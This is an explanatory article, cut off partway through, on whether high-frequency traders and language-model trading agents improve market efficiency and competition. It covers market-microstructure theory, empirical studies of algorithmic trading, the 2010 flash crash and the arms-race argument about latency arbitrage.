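# Do high-frequency traders and language-model trading agents make financial markets more efficient and competitive?

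## How markets set prices, and what efficiency and competition mean

In high-frequency trading, a firm uses computers to trade with its own money, reacts to events within microseconds or milliseconds, and holds its positions briefly. These firms, also called fast traders, have done a large part of the trading in stocks, futures and currencies for about two decades. Since 2023 some investors have also used language-model trading agents. In these systems a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, reads news or company reports and decides on trades, with or without a person's approval.

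People disagree about whether high-frequency traders and language-model trading agents make markets work better. "Better" usually means more efficient or more competitive, and economists use each of those words in several senses. Trading can be very cheap even when share prices reflect little information about the companies. A market can also have dozens of trading firms that all earn more than they would if they competed hard. Distinguishing these senses requires knowing how an exchange turns orders into prices.

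### The limit order book

Most modern stock and futures exchanges run a limit order book, an electronic list of offers to trade. A limit order states a quantity and the worst price its sender will accept. It waits in the book until someone trades against it or the sender cancels it. A market order states only a quantity and trades at once against the best offers waiting. Offers to buy are bids and offers to sell are asks. An invented book for one share might look like this:

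| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | $100.04 | 900 |
| Ask | $100.03 | 500 |
| Ask | $100.02 | 300 |
| Bid | $99.98 | 400 |
| Bid | $99.97 | 600 |
| Bid | $99.95 | 1,000 |

The gap between the best bid and the best ask, here 4 cents, is the quoted spread. Researchers usually treat the midpoint between them, $100.00, as the market's current estimate of what the share is worth. Someone who sends a market order to buy 500 shares gets 300 at $100.02 and the other 200 at $100.03, an average of $100.024, and the best ask rises to $100.03. Large orders therefore cost more per share than small ones. When several orders have the same price, most exchanges fill the earliest first, which is one reason traders pay for speed.

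In the first quarter of 2026, only 37.7% of European share trading took place on order books where trading is continuous and quotes are public, according to Cboe's *European Equities Q1 2026 Review* (2026). Much of the rest went through auctions and through dealers who trade directly with their customers.

Many of the waiting orders belong to market makers, who post a bid and an ask at the same time and hope to trade on both. A maker who buys at $99.98 from one investor and sells at $100.02 to another earns 4 cents a share and ends up holding no shares. In return, the investors get liquidity, which means they can trade now without waiting for each other to turn up.

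### Why a market maker widens the spread

Some of a market maker's customers know more than the maker does. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $101 or $99, with equal odds, and that 10 traders in every 100 already know which. The other 90 buy or sell at random. If the share is worth $101, all 10 informed traders buy along with 45 of the others, so 55 traders buy. If it is worth $99, only the 45 buy. A buy order therefore raises the probability that the share is worth $101 from 50% to 55%, and a maker who sells at the midpoint of $100 loses money on average. The break-even ask is 55% of $101 plus 45% of $99, or $100.10. By the same reasoning, the break-even bid is $99.90.

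So the maker quotes a spread of 20 cents even though it has no costs to cover and makes no profit. If 20 traders in 100 know the answer, the break-even spread doubles to 40 cents. Economists call the maker's loss to these informed traders adverse selection, and uninformed customers pay for it through the spread. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom worked out the general version of this argument in 1985.

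A customer without secret knowledge can still cause a market maker to lose money by being slightly faster. When news arrives, a quote that was fair a moment ago may be wrong, and the customer can trade at the old price before the maker cancels the quote. This is called latency arbitrage.

### What a trade costs, and who keeps the money

The quoted spread only describes prices on offer, so researchers prefer to measure what traders actually pay. The effective spread is twice the difference between the price a trader gets and the midpoint at the time of the trade. Researchers double the difference to make it comparable with the quoted spread, which covers a purchase and a sale. For a single trade, it is easier to use half the effective spread, called the effective half-spread.

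Take a purchase at $100.02 when the midpoint is $100.00. The buyer pays an effective half-spread of 2 cents. Five minutes later the midpoint is $100.015. The price has moved 1.5 cents in the direction of the trade, and this movement is the price impact. The maker sold for $100.02 something that the market now values at $100.015, and so keeps half a cent:

effective half-spread (2.0 cents) = price impact (1.5 cents) + amount the maker keeps (0.5 cents)

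Researchers call the maker's part the realised half-spread. It is revenue before the costs of computers, data and exchange fees.

The split matters because trading costs can fall for different reasons. If the 2 cents drop to 1.6 because the maker now keeps only 0.1 cents, makers are probably competing harder. If the drop comes entirely out of price impact, competition may not have changed. Instead, fewer of the buyers knew something the makers didn't, or makers got better at withdrawing old quotes before anyone could trade on them.

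This calculation has two weaknesses. Unrelated news can move the midpoint within five minutes, so the measure is informative only as an average over many trades. The five-minute window is also a convention. A fast market maker may have bought the share back after two seconds at $100.005 and made 1.5 cents, three times the five-minute figure.

### Efficient prices and informative prices

Suppose a company announces at 4:01 p.m. that its profits have doubled, and its share price jumps to the right new level within a millisecond. The price was highly efficient, because it reflected the information traders had as soon as they had it. But it was not very informative. Price informativeness is how much prices reveal about an asset's future value, including facts that someone has to dig up. The day before the announcement, this price revealed nothing about the rise in profits, although a diligent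 analyst could have found signs of it by counting the lorries leaving the company's warehouses.

Efficiency protects investors from trading at out-of-date prices, while informativeness matters to anyone who relies on share prices to decide where capital should go. A price that changes only after a company's press release can't help them anticipate the news in it.

Tests of efficiency mostly look for patterns in past prices. A common test uses the variance ratio, which divides the variance of ten-minute returns, for example, by ten times the variance of one-minute returns. If nobody can predict price changes from earlier ones, the ratio equals one. A ratio below one means that prices tend to overshoot and come back, and a ratio above one means that they tend to keep moving in the same direction. Distance from one in either direction counts as inefficiency.

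The share in the example could pass this test perfectly on the day before the announcement. To measure informativeness, researchers have to compare prices with what happens afterwards, for instance by checking how well they forecast later earnings.

### Kyle's price rule

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) introduced the model that many later studies of informed trading start from. It has one asset and three kinds of trader. An insider knows what the asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing money for a house. Market makers see only the net order flow (total buying minus total selling) and cannot tell who placed which orders.

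Kyle assumes that makers earn zero profit on average, so the price they set is their best estimate of the asset's value given the order flow. The estimate turns out to be a straight line:

p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

Here p₀ is the expected value before trading, x is the insider's order, u is the sum of the noise traders' orders, and λ (lambda) is how much the price moves per share of net buying. The depth of the market, 1/λ, is the number of shares it takes to move the price by one dollar.

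Two conditions determine λ. The insider, who knows the true value v, picks the order that maximises profit, (v − p₀ − λx)x, and that order is x = (v − p₀)/2λ. Buying more would push up the price of every share in the order. The makers, for their part, choose λ so that the price is right on average, given that the insider behaves this way. Kyle (2023) restates the solution as

λ = ½ × σᵥ/σᵤ

where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the asset's value, a measure of how much there is to know, and σᵤ is the standard deviation of noise trading.

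Suppose σᵥ is $2 and σᵤ is 10,000 shares. Then λ is $0.0001, so every 100 shares of net buying raise the price by a cent. If the expected value is $100 and the insider knows that the true value is $103, the insider buys 15,000 shares. On average the price rises to $101.50, halfway to the true value. If noise trading doubles, the insider buys 30,000 shares, the average price is still $101.50, and the insider's average profit doubles from $22,500 to $45,000. The extra noise lets the insider hide a larger order without making the price any less accurate.

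The model also shows how efficiency differs from informativeness. The price of $101.50 is efficient because it is the best estimate anyone could form from the order flow. But after one round of trading it contains only half of the insider's information, meaning that the remaining uncertainty about the asset's value (its variance) is half of what it was. In Kyle's version with continuous trading, the insider reveals the information gradually through trades, and the price contains all of it by the end.

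The linear relationship between order size and price change depends a good deal on the models' mathematical assumptions. Bagnoli, Viswanathan and Holden (2001) point out that virtually all models that produce a linear rule assume normally distributed variables. In a real market, doubling an order need not double its effect on the price. A more robust result is that prices respond more to each order when there is more private information and less noise to hide it.

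### Why prices cannot reveal everything

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz argued that market prices cannot contain all information as long as information costs something to gather.

In their model, any investor can pay for research that reveals the discoverable part of an asset's return. Those who pay buy when the news is good and push the price up. Those who don't pay try to infer from the price what the others have learned, but they can do so only imperfectly because random changes in the asset's supply also move the price. As more investors pay for research, the price reveals more of what they found, and the advantage of paying shrinks. The number who pay settles where paying and not paying leave an investor equally well off.

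Without the random changes in supply, the price would reveal the research completely, so everyone could learn it for free and nobody would have a reason to pay for it. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no research, and a single investor could profit by doing some. Neither situation can last. Prices in a real market must therefore stay wrong enough to pay the people who correct them, which Grossman and Stiglitz call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium."

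Their worked example gives a formula for how informative prices become when some investors pay for research and others do not:

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and the discoverable part of the return, so a value of 1 would mean that the price reveals all of that part. The cost of research is c, investors' aversion to risk is a, and n is the variance of the discoverable part of the return divided by the variance of the undiscoverable part. When n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, ρ² is about 0.89. Halving the cost of research raises ρ² to about 0.95.

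The formula includes the cost of research but not noise. More noise makes research easier to hide and therefore more profitable, which draws in just enough additional researchers to cancel the noise's effect. The paper comes up in discussions of language models because they make reading, and so research, cheaper. By the same logic, anything that reduces what researchers earn without reducing what they spend should make prices less informative. Grossman and Stiglitz also expected trading to decline when information is very cheap, since people who all know the same thing have less reason to trade with one another.

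### What "competitive" can mean

Counting firms is the simplest test of competition, but it is not a very good one because it doesn't measure whether firms are willing to undercut each other. In Kyle's model, two market makers who are willing to do so are enough to bring their profits down to zero. A market with twenty market makers could still have wide spreads if they preferred not to undercut each other.

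Another test is the cost of trading. Investors care about the effective spread, and the realised half-spread roughly measures how much of it market makers earn as revenue. Low costs are good for investors whatever produces them, but they don't show whether informed traders are competing with each other.

The insider in the example above had no competitors. At $101.50 there was still $1.50 to be made on every further share, but the insider stopped buying to protect the profit on the shares already in the order. If two insiders with identical knowledge trade in the same market, each for its own gain, each worries less about moving the price because part of the resulting loss falls on the other. When the model is solved for two insiders, the price moves two-thirds of the way to the value on average, to $102. Before they know the value, the two can expect to make about $9,430 in total, compared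 with $10,000 for a lone insider. If they came to trade as one, they would recover the missing $570 at the expense of noise traders. That gain would be a supra-competitive profit, meaning a profit above what traders earn when each competes for its own immediate gain. The price would also become less accurate, because it would again contain only half of the insiders' information.

### What fast traders do, and how much of the market they are

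Algorithmic trading is a wider category than high-frequency trading. European Union law applies the term wherever a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, 2026). A pension fund that uses software to spread a purchase over an afternoon is therefore an algorithmic trader, but not a high-frequency one.

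American law did not define high-frequency trading when the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* appeared in 2014. The report quotes five characteristics that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, listed in 2010: very fast programs for generating and sending orders; servers next to the exchange's own and direct data feeds; very short holding periods; many orders that the firm cancels soon after sending them; and little or no position held overnight.

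Japan has a legal definition of high-speed trading and has required high-speed traders to register since April 2018, so it is one of the few places with good official numbers. According to *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025), from the country's Financial Services Agency, 55 firms were registered at the end of June 2025. Between January 2024 and June 2025, they accounted for 32% to 37% of the value of share trading in Tokyo each month. On the Osaka Exchange, which trades futures and options, their share was roughly 35% to 50%, and in one popular contract, the Nikkei 225 mini future, 60% to 70%.

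The agency also sorts this trading by strategy. The definitions below come from the Japanese edition, the FSA's *高速取引行為の動向について* (2025). The percentages are approximate shares of fast traders' total trading value.

| Strategy | How it makes money | Tokyo shares | Osaka futures and options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market making | Quotes to both buyers and sellers and earns the spread | 15% | 20% |
| Arbitrage | Trades on price gaps between related assets, or between markets for the same asset | 15% | 10% |
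| Directional | Predicts where the price will go in the near future | 45% | 30% |
| Other | None of the above | 25% | 40% |

In Tokyo, fast traders do three times as much directional trading as market making by value, although defenders of fast trading often describe it as the modern form of market making. Directional traders can also supply liquidity, by posting limit orders and waiting. About 90% of the orders that fast traders send in Tokyo are conventional, mainly limit orders. Most of the rest are "immediate or cancel" orders, which trade at once at the stated price or better, with any unfilled part cancelled.

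Fast traders make up a much larger share of orders than of trades. In Tokyo, they send about 75% of new orders and about 85% of cancellations, but account for only 30% to 40% of executed orders. Some of that gap is expected, because traders who post quotes have to withdraw them when they go out of date. Critics see the gap as a sign that liquidity disappears when an investor tries to trade.

Shares of volume are also easy to misread. The Japanese figures count both sides of every trade, so when a pension fund buys from a fast trader, half of the counted volume belongs to the fast trader. A share of 35% could mean that fast traders take part in anything from 35% of trading, if they trade only with each other, to 70%, if they never do.

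Estimates of how much trading is high-frequency depend on the definition used as well as on what is counted. *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders*, from WatersTechnology, reports two measurements of the same trading by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. When ESMA counted only specialised firms, high-frequency trading made up 24% of the value traded and 58% of orders. When it classified activity stock by stock, which brought in investment banks that trade fast in some shares and slowly in others, the figures were 43% and 76%. According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA* (2014), the sample was 100 stocks from nine countries in May 2013, so the figures are now more useful for showing the effect of definitions than for describing European markets. Global Trading's *Japanese buyside traders seek defence against HFT* gives a more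 recent estimate of 17% for Eurex, a European derivatives exchange, though this is the magazine's own analysis.

The evidence for the United States is even weaker than the Japanese figures. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*, an undated trade-press article, puts fast traders at just over half of share volume, which is plausible.

Japan's FSA has a mixed view of these firms. Its rulebook for supervisors, the *Comprehensive Guidelines for Supervision of Financial Instruments Business Operators, etc. (Supplementary Guidelines)* (July 2026), describes high-speed traders as liquidity providers and notes the argument that narrower spreads benefit ordinary investors. The agency's concerns include market stability, fairness between investors, and whether prices will still reflect companies' medium- to long-term value.

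## The case that fast traders improve prices and liquidity

Defenders of fast trading argue that it reduces market makers' losses on out-of-date quotes. A person quoting prices for a hundred stocks will often be late to update them when news arrives, and has to charge all customers enough to cover the resulting losses. A computer can update all hundred quotes whenever the market moves, so it loses less and can charge less.

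In the earlier example, a buyer pays an effective half-spread of 2 cents, of which 1.5 cents is price impact and the maker keeps the other half cent. If quicker quoting cuts the average price impact to 1 cent, the maker can charge 1.5 cents and still keep half a cent. Whether the maker lowers its charge depends on whether rivals would otherwise take the business.

Defenders also point to arbitrage. The prices of a future on a share index and a fund that holds the same shares should move together. If a large purchase pushes up the future but not the fund, a program can buy the fund, sell the future and keep the difference, and its trades push the two prices back together. People did this before computers, but they took longer to notice the gap.

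But market makers' customers can buy computers too. If they use them to trade on outdated quotes sooner, makers lose more and have to widen their spreads. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2007) warned that this could become an arms race in which both sides pay for speed and liquidity gets worse. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether algorithmic trading improves liquidity or worsens it.

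Spreads on the New York Stock Exchange fell between early 2001 and the end of 2005 as algorithmic trading grew. Over the same period, electronic messages (orders, cancellations and trade reports) for an average large share rose from about 35 a minute to about 250. This doesn't show that algorithms narrowed spreads, because many other things changed in those years and cheap trading may itself attract algorithms. When Hendershott and colleagues removed the changes that all shares had in common, the association reversed, and months of unusually heavy algorithmic trading in a share went with slightly wider spreads. To learn what algorithms cause, researchers need an event that changed the amount of algorithmic trading for a reason unrelated to spreads.

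### New York's automatic quotes

Such an event occurred at the New York Stock Exchange in 2003. Until then, floor clerks typed in most changes to the best bid and ask by hand, and they could barely keep up. The exchange replaced them with software called autoquote, which published a new quote whenever the order book changed. This helped trading programs a lot, because they could now see current prices immediately.

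The exchange introduced autoquote in stages, starting with six large shares on January 29, adding more than 200 over the next two months, and switching on the rest on May 27. This let researchers compare shares that already had automatic quotes with those that did not yet have them. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affected the whole market, such as the rise in share prices that spring.

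Hendershott and colleagues made this comparison for 1,082 shares between December 2002 and July 2003. They couldn't see which orders came from computers, so they used the number of messages per dollar traded as a stand-in. Message traffic rose by about 50% in the most active shares as autoquote arrived, and both quoted and effective spreads narrowed in the largest two-fifths of companies. For the very largest companies, a typical increase in algorithmic trading (one standard deviation) reduced the adverse-selection part of the half-spread by about 1.2 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or 0.6 cents on a $50 share. That reduction equals about a third of these companies' average effective half-spread, which was 3.62 basis points.

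Makers' revenue per trade went up, although the researchers had expected algorithms to narrow spreads by competing with the human dealers on the floor. Price impact fell by more than the spread did, and makers kept the difference. The floor dealers' share of trading in the largest companies declined, which suggests that the extra money went to other traders. Hendershott and colleagues think that only a few firms had good algorithms at first, because these take time and money to build, and that those few didn't have to compete very hard with each other.

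So the New York evidence supports the claim about stale quotes better than the claim about competition, and it is mostly about large companies. The spreads of smaller companies showed no reliable change, perhaps because the exchange switched most of them on together at the very end, leaving few shares to compare them with. The estimates also don't extrapolate well. Applied to a typical change in algorithmic trading from 2001 to 2005, they imply that quoted half-spreads fell by 5.8 basis points, when the average effective half-spread over those years was only 3.7.

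The final version of the study came out in 2011. Its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011), adds that algorithmic trading "enhances the informativeness of quotes". This means that more of the price adjustment happens when traders revise their quotes, and less when they trade. It does not mean that prices reveal more about companies' future profits.

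### Canada and the wider world

Canadian data from 2012 suggest that trading becomes more expensive when algorithms are less active. In April of that year, a change in regulatory fees made it more expensive to send and cancel large numbers of orders. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) found that trades, quotes and cancellations then fell by 30% and spreads across the market rose by 9%. Institutions paid more for their market orders, but small private investors did not. Both groups lost more to adverse selection on their limit orders.

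Brogaard and Garriott studied Alpha, a new Canadian stock exchange that 11 fast firms joined over four years. As they joined, Alpha's spreads approached those of the much larger Toronto Stock Exchange, and other traders paid lower effective spreads. Realised spreads, the part that market makers keep, also fell, which had not happened in New York in 2003. This fits the idea that early firms earned a premium that later entrants competed away.

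It also contradicts models in which liquidity gets worse as more fast traders enter. In those models, fast firms compete by undercutting each other's prices. Brogaard and Garriott argue that they behave more like firms that compete through the quantities they offer. In that kind of market, each new entrant improves the terms a little, so the number of firms matters more than in Kyle's model, where two market makers willing to undercut each other are enough to make prices competitive.

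*Algorithmic Trading and Market Quality* (Boehmer, Fong and Wu, 2021) is the study with the widest coverage, spanning 42 exchanges in 37 countries from 2001 to 2011, with about 21,500 companies in an average year. Boehmer and colleagues used the arrival of co-location instead of autoquote. Co-location is a service that lets traders put their servers next to the exchange's own. Twenty-two of the markets introduced it during the period, and the researchers compared the year before with the year after.

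They found that an increase of one standard deviation in algorithmic trading narrowed effective spreads by 0.7 standard deviations, again more through lower price impact than through lower revenue for market makers. Prices also became more efficient by the usual tests, because past returns predicted future returns less well.

Boehmer and colleagues also studied what pension funds and other institutions pay to fill large orders. Such an order can take hours, and critics suspect that fast traders detect it and move the price against the institution before it is filled. The institution could then pay more overall even if the spread on each small trade were narrow. The researchers measured how far prices moved against institutions over the whole order, and this cost also fell when algorithmic trading increased. This is better evidence for the defenders than narrow spreads, because it is close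 to what a large investor actually pays.

But short-term volatility rose on every measure. Some of this could be healthy, because prices that react to news faster also jump more. However, the increase remained after the researchers held efficiency and spreads constant, and it extended well beyond news announcements. On the days when algorithmic trading added to volatility, it also made liquidity worse. Spreads improved less for small companies than for large ones, and most measures of volatility rose more. Small companies' prices became hardly any more efficient, and institutions did not reliably save money when trading their shares.

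Co-location is a weaker natural experiment than autoquote. An exchange normally offers it for all its shares at once, which makes it harder to rule out the effects of other changes in the same market during those two years. The result on volatility is also in dispute. Boehmer and colleagues note that Hagströmer and Nordén found the opposite for fast market makers in 30 Stockholm shares. *Research on the impact of algorithmic trading on market volatility*, which uses detailed order data from the Shenzhen exchange, likewise reports that algorithmic trading lowers volatility. Algorithmic trading also narrows spreads in Shenzhen but reduces depth, so fewer shares are available at the quoted prices. Someone buying 100 shares gains from that combination, but someone buying 100,000 may not.

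### What fast traders know, and for how long

Message counts include every kind of algorithm, even a pension fund's software for splitting up an order. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) used more precise data from NASDAQ, covering trades in 120 stocks in 2008 and 2009 and marking whether each side of each trade was one of 26 high-frequency firms. These firms accounted for about 42% of trading volume in large companies and 18% in small ones.

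The researchers split each share's price into two parts:

pₜ = mₜ + sₜ

Here pₜ is the (logarithm of the) midpoint at second t. The permanent part, mₜ, moves only when there is new information, and nobody can predict its next move from its past ones. The temporary part, sₜ, is a pricing error that fades. Suppose a fund sells a large block of shares and pushes the price from $50.00 to $49.95, although nothing about the company has changed. That 5-cent drop is a pricing error. If the company then wins a contract that makes each share worth 10 cents more, that 10-cent gain is permanent.

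A trader who makes prices more accurate should buy when the permanent part is about to rise or when the error has made the share too cheap. Fast traders did both on average. In large companies, each $10,000 of unexpected net buying by fast traders was associated with a rise of 0.21 basis points in the permanent part of the price. The pattern came from orders that traded immediately against someone else's quote. Fast traders' waiting limit orders tended to lose to better-informed traders, as a market maker's orders do in theory. The average pattern is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that fast traders mainly make money by pushing prices in the wrong direction, though it doesn't rule out that some of them sometimes do.

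Brogaard and colleagues also estimated that the firms earned about 43 cents per $10,000 traded, after exchange fees but before the cost of staff and computers. In the shares of large companies, the firms' waiting limit orders lost money before counting the rebates that NASDAQ pays to traders who supply liquidity. The researchers read these thin margins as a sign of reasonable competition. Because the firms trade so much, their total earnings from American shares still came to very roughly $5 billion a year, by the researchers' estimate.

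How much other people benefit from this depends on how long pricing errors would last without fast traders. Fast traders' orders predicted price changes no more than three or four seconds ahead. About half of a pricing error was left after one second, which implies that only about a twentieth was left after four. But these measurements come from a market full of fast traders, and Brogaard and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how other people would behave if the fast traders were absent. Slower traders might correct the same errors in a minute, or in five seconds.

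Fast traders' buying and selling followed economic announcements, movements in the wider market, and imbalances between the buy and sell orders waiting in the book. All of this information is public or for sale, so trading on it a few seconds sooner makes prices more efficient but not more informative. A 2018 study by Weller found that algorithmic trading can even make prices less informative, because investors do less research.

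Counting only trades also leaves out most of what fast traders do. If the best ask is $50.02 and a maker replaces it with one at $50.05, the midpoint rises even though nobody has traded. The same researchers, Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, therefore looked at all orders in *Price Discovery without Trading* (2019). A single market order moved the price more than a single limit order, but limit orders were so much more numerous that they accounted for most price discovery, the process by which new information gets into prices. Most of those limit orders came from fast traders. According to an abstract for a seminar on this research at Imperial College London, fast traders account for 60–80% of price discovery, and each of their limit orders had 50% more impact on the price than other traders' did.

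That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because measures of this kind give credit to whoever moves the price first, even if someone else would have moved it a moment later. If two traders read the same announcement and one reacts a millisecond sooner, that trader can get nearly all of the credit. The figure does show that modern prices move mainly because computers revise their quotes, as the defenders' argument about stale quotes predicts.

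### Who gets the benefit

Narrow spreads and accurate prices are supposed to make people better off, but researchers can't check this directly in real markets because nobody knows what each trader thought the asset was worth. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets those values. *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth, 2023) reports an experiment in which people traded an asset that was worth more to some of them than to others. The group as a whole gained each time the asset passed from someone who valued it less to someone who valued it more. Partway through, a public announcement revealed information about the asset's value.

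In some markets a human played the part of one large trader. In others the researchers gave that role to a passive program that posted limit orders like a market maker, or to an aggressive program that waited for the announcement and traded against any quote the news had made out of date.

| Large trader | Share of possible gains achieved | Effect on the average human trader |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 35% | (comparison) |
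| Passive program | 60% | No change |
| Aggressive program | 43% (not reliably different from 35%) | Earned less |

The passive program made the market work better, mostly because more accurate prices helped the asset reach the people who valued it most. It also narrowed the spread, but almost all of the extra gain went to the program itself. The aggressive program took money from human traders who were slow to cancel their quotes, and it did little good for the group as a whole. It earned 49% more than the passive one, so a firm that cared only about profit would choose it.

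Prices became more accurate and less volatile with either program, but the human traders lost money. This is a problem for most of the evidence above, because a researcher who looked only at price accuracy would have approved of this market. Perhaps unexpectedly, traders who scored low on a reasoning test earned more when a program was present than when everyone was human, while those who scored high earned less.

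The program in these markets had no rival, which may be why it could keep the gain. On Alpha, where fast firms arrived one after another, other traders did get better terms. The experiment also left out the cost of building fast systems, and the argument that the race for speed is a tax on investors depends mainly on how large that cost is.

### The flash crash of 2010

Critics also object that the average spread is a poor guide to whether anyone will trade when markets are in turmoil. The example they cite most often is the flash crash of May 6, 2010.

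American share prices had already been falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program took no account of price and aimed to make up 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, so it sold faster when others traded more.

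By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price was dropping fast. The buy orders left in the book added up to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. The exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. Individual shares and funds took longer to recover. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 of them went through at prices at least 60% away from their prices a few minutes earlier. By about 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

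This description comes from the American regulators' joint report, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. *The Flash Crash* uses records of every E-mini trade, by account, for that day and the three days before. It classes 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because they traded extremely often and held very little at any time.

The fast traders stayed in the E-mini market. Their share of volume fell from 34% on the previous days to 29%, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded more contracts than usual. But they didn't hold on to what they bought. As a group they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, around 5% of what the mutual fund company wanted to sell. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier to the few buyers with orders still waiting, while the price fell further. The slower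 market makers in the sample kept the contracts they had bought until after the pause. According to the regulators' report, fast traders were behind about half of the volume in the last 14 seconds before the pause, more than 27,000 contracts, yet on balance they bought only about 200, because they were mostly passing the same contracts around.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between price changes and fast traders' holdings was the same during the crash as on the days before it. This suggests that fast traders did not suddenly start trading differently, and it fits the common view that they didn't start the crash. But it is only a weak defence, because they normally buy a little and sell it again within moments, which works well only when another buyer is about to arrive. The E-mini market also did not oblige any firm to keep quoting prices.

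Most of the contracts that long-term investors were selling went instead to traders who could hold larger positions. Many of these traders were probably arbitrageurs who bought futures and sold shares at the same time. Their buying helped the futures market, but their selling carried the fall into the stock market, so the arbitrage that normally keeps prices in line spread a pricing error.

### Other volatile days

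One afternoon is too little evidence to show what fast traders do under stress. Brogaard and colleagues used data that included the 2008 financial crisis and looked separately at the most volatile tenth of days for the shares in their sample. Fast traders' share of trading rose slightly on those days, including trades in which they supplied the liquidity, and they still traded against pricing errors. But these are totals for whole days, so they can't show whether a firm stopped quoting for the worst ten minutes and then came back.

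Order-by-order data are less reassuring. The 2019 study found that as volatility rose, there were fewer limit orders and they contributed less to price discovery, because fast traders changed their behaviour. According to Markets Media, a study by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, found that fast market makers in German government bond and share index futures typically pulled out when volatility was high, which added to the volatility. Research by Anand and Venkataraman, cited by Boehmer and colleagues, found that fast firms in Toronto tended to withdraw at the same time when conditions were difficult. This is a bigger problem than one market maker leaving for a few minutes, which a market can easily handle.

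Australian evidence helps explain why researchers disagree about whether fast traders enter or leave the market in periods of stress. ASIC (2018), the country's markets regulator, found that high-frequency trading rises rapidly in such periods. Trading volume can rise without liquidity improving, because it includes trades by fast traders who rush to sell as well as by those who stand ready to buy. ASIC also found that the costs fast traders impose on other users had been declining, but that outbreaks of volatility could reverse the decline.

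*The Impact of HFT on Liquidity and Price Discovery*, by Frino, Garcia and Zhou, studies Australian interest-rate futures after the exchange introduced co-location in 2012. High-frequency trading increased sharply around economic announcements, and more contracts were waiting at the quoted prices. But spreads hardly improved just before an announcement, when uncertainty is greatest. *High-Frequency Trading and Market Quality*, which uses regulators' records of individual futures accounts, finds that markets with more fast traders have lower trading costs, but that part of this benefit disappears when those firms trade aggressively to cut their positions. Fast traders did this in the seconds before the trading pause in 2010.

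These studies suggest that fast traders stay active in turbulent markets but offer less to people who need to trade. The fair comparison is with human market makers, who also step back when they are losing money. *Radical Complexity* (2021) argues that liquidity is inherently unstable whoever supplies it, and that fast trading has not made large price jumps more frequent, after correcting for technical glitches and bugs. But that correction excludes one of the risks of using computers to trade, and an investor who sells at an absurd price because of a software error still loses money.

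The detailed records in these studies are now fairly old, and the firms and their systems have changed. Japan's official figures cover more recent shocks, but only month by month. Fast traders' monthly share of trading in Tokyo stayed within a narrow range from January 2024 to June 2025. That period includes August 5, 2024, when the Nikkei 225 share index fell by 12% in a day, and the turmoil over American tariffs in April 2025. Fast traders evidently did not abandon the market for weeks at a time, but monthly figures can't show whether they were still posting quotes during the worst hour of August 5.

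## The case that the race for speed taxes investors

Critics of fast trading can accept that automation narrowed spreads and still think investors pay too much. They argue that market makers lose money to latency arbitrage and recover it from every investor through the spread. Budish, Cramton and Shim made this argument in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They blamed the way exchanges process orders, and thought the losses would continue even if every firm were equally fast and well informed.

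### Five fast firms and one stale quote

Suppose five trading firms are equally fast and none has private information. One of them quotes a share at $99.99 bid and $100.01 ask, so investors pay an effective half-spread of 1 cent. Then the price of a related future jumps, and all five firms work out at the same instant that the share is now worth $100.10.

The quoting firm sends a message to cancel its ask. The other four send orders to buy at $100.01, because the share is now worth 9 cents more than that. The five messages arrive at almost the same time, but a limit order book handles messages one at a time, so each has a one-in-five chance of being first. The quoting firm cancels in time in one race out of five and sells at the old price in the other four, so over all races it loses an average of 7.2 cents a share. Each rival wins one race in five and gains an average of 1.8 cents a share.

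The firm will only go on quoting if investors pay it enough between one piece of news and the next. Suppose nine investors trade in that time, all for the same number of shares, and each pays 1 cent a share. The firm collects 9 cents, loses 7.2 and keeps 1.8, which is exactly what it would earn by racing for somebody else's quote. If the spread were wider, quoting would pay better than racing and a rival would undercut it. If the spread were narrower, all five firms would rather race than quote. The half-spread h settles where

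n × h = J − h

Here n is the number of trades investors make between one piece of news and the next, and J is how far the news moves the share's value. In the example, 9h = 10 − h, so h is 1 cent.

The number of firms doesn't appear in the formula. With ten firms, the quoting firm would lose nine races in ten and each firm would earn 0.9 cents, but investors would still pay a half-spread of 1 cent. Faster equipment doesn't help investors either. A firm that buys a quicker connection wins every race until the others buy the same one. Each firm's odds then return to one in five, and all of them have higher costs. In the model, firms keep entering and spending until the cost of speed uses up the whole prize.

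### Finding races in London's messages

Budish, Cramton and Shim could put a value on only one kind of race, in which traders compete to profit from price gaps between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index. They valued it at about $75 million a year. Ordinary market data don't show how many other races there are, because they leave out attempts to trade that came too late.

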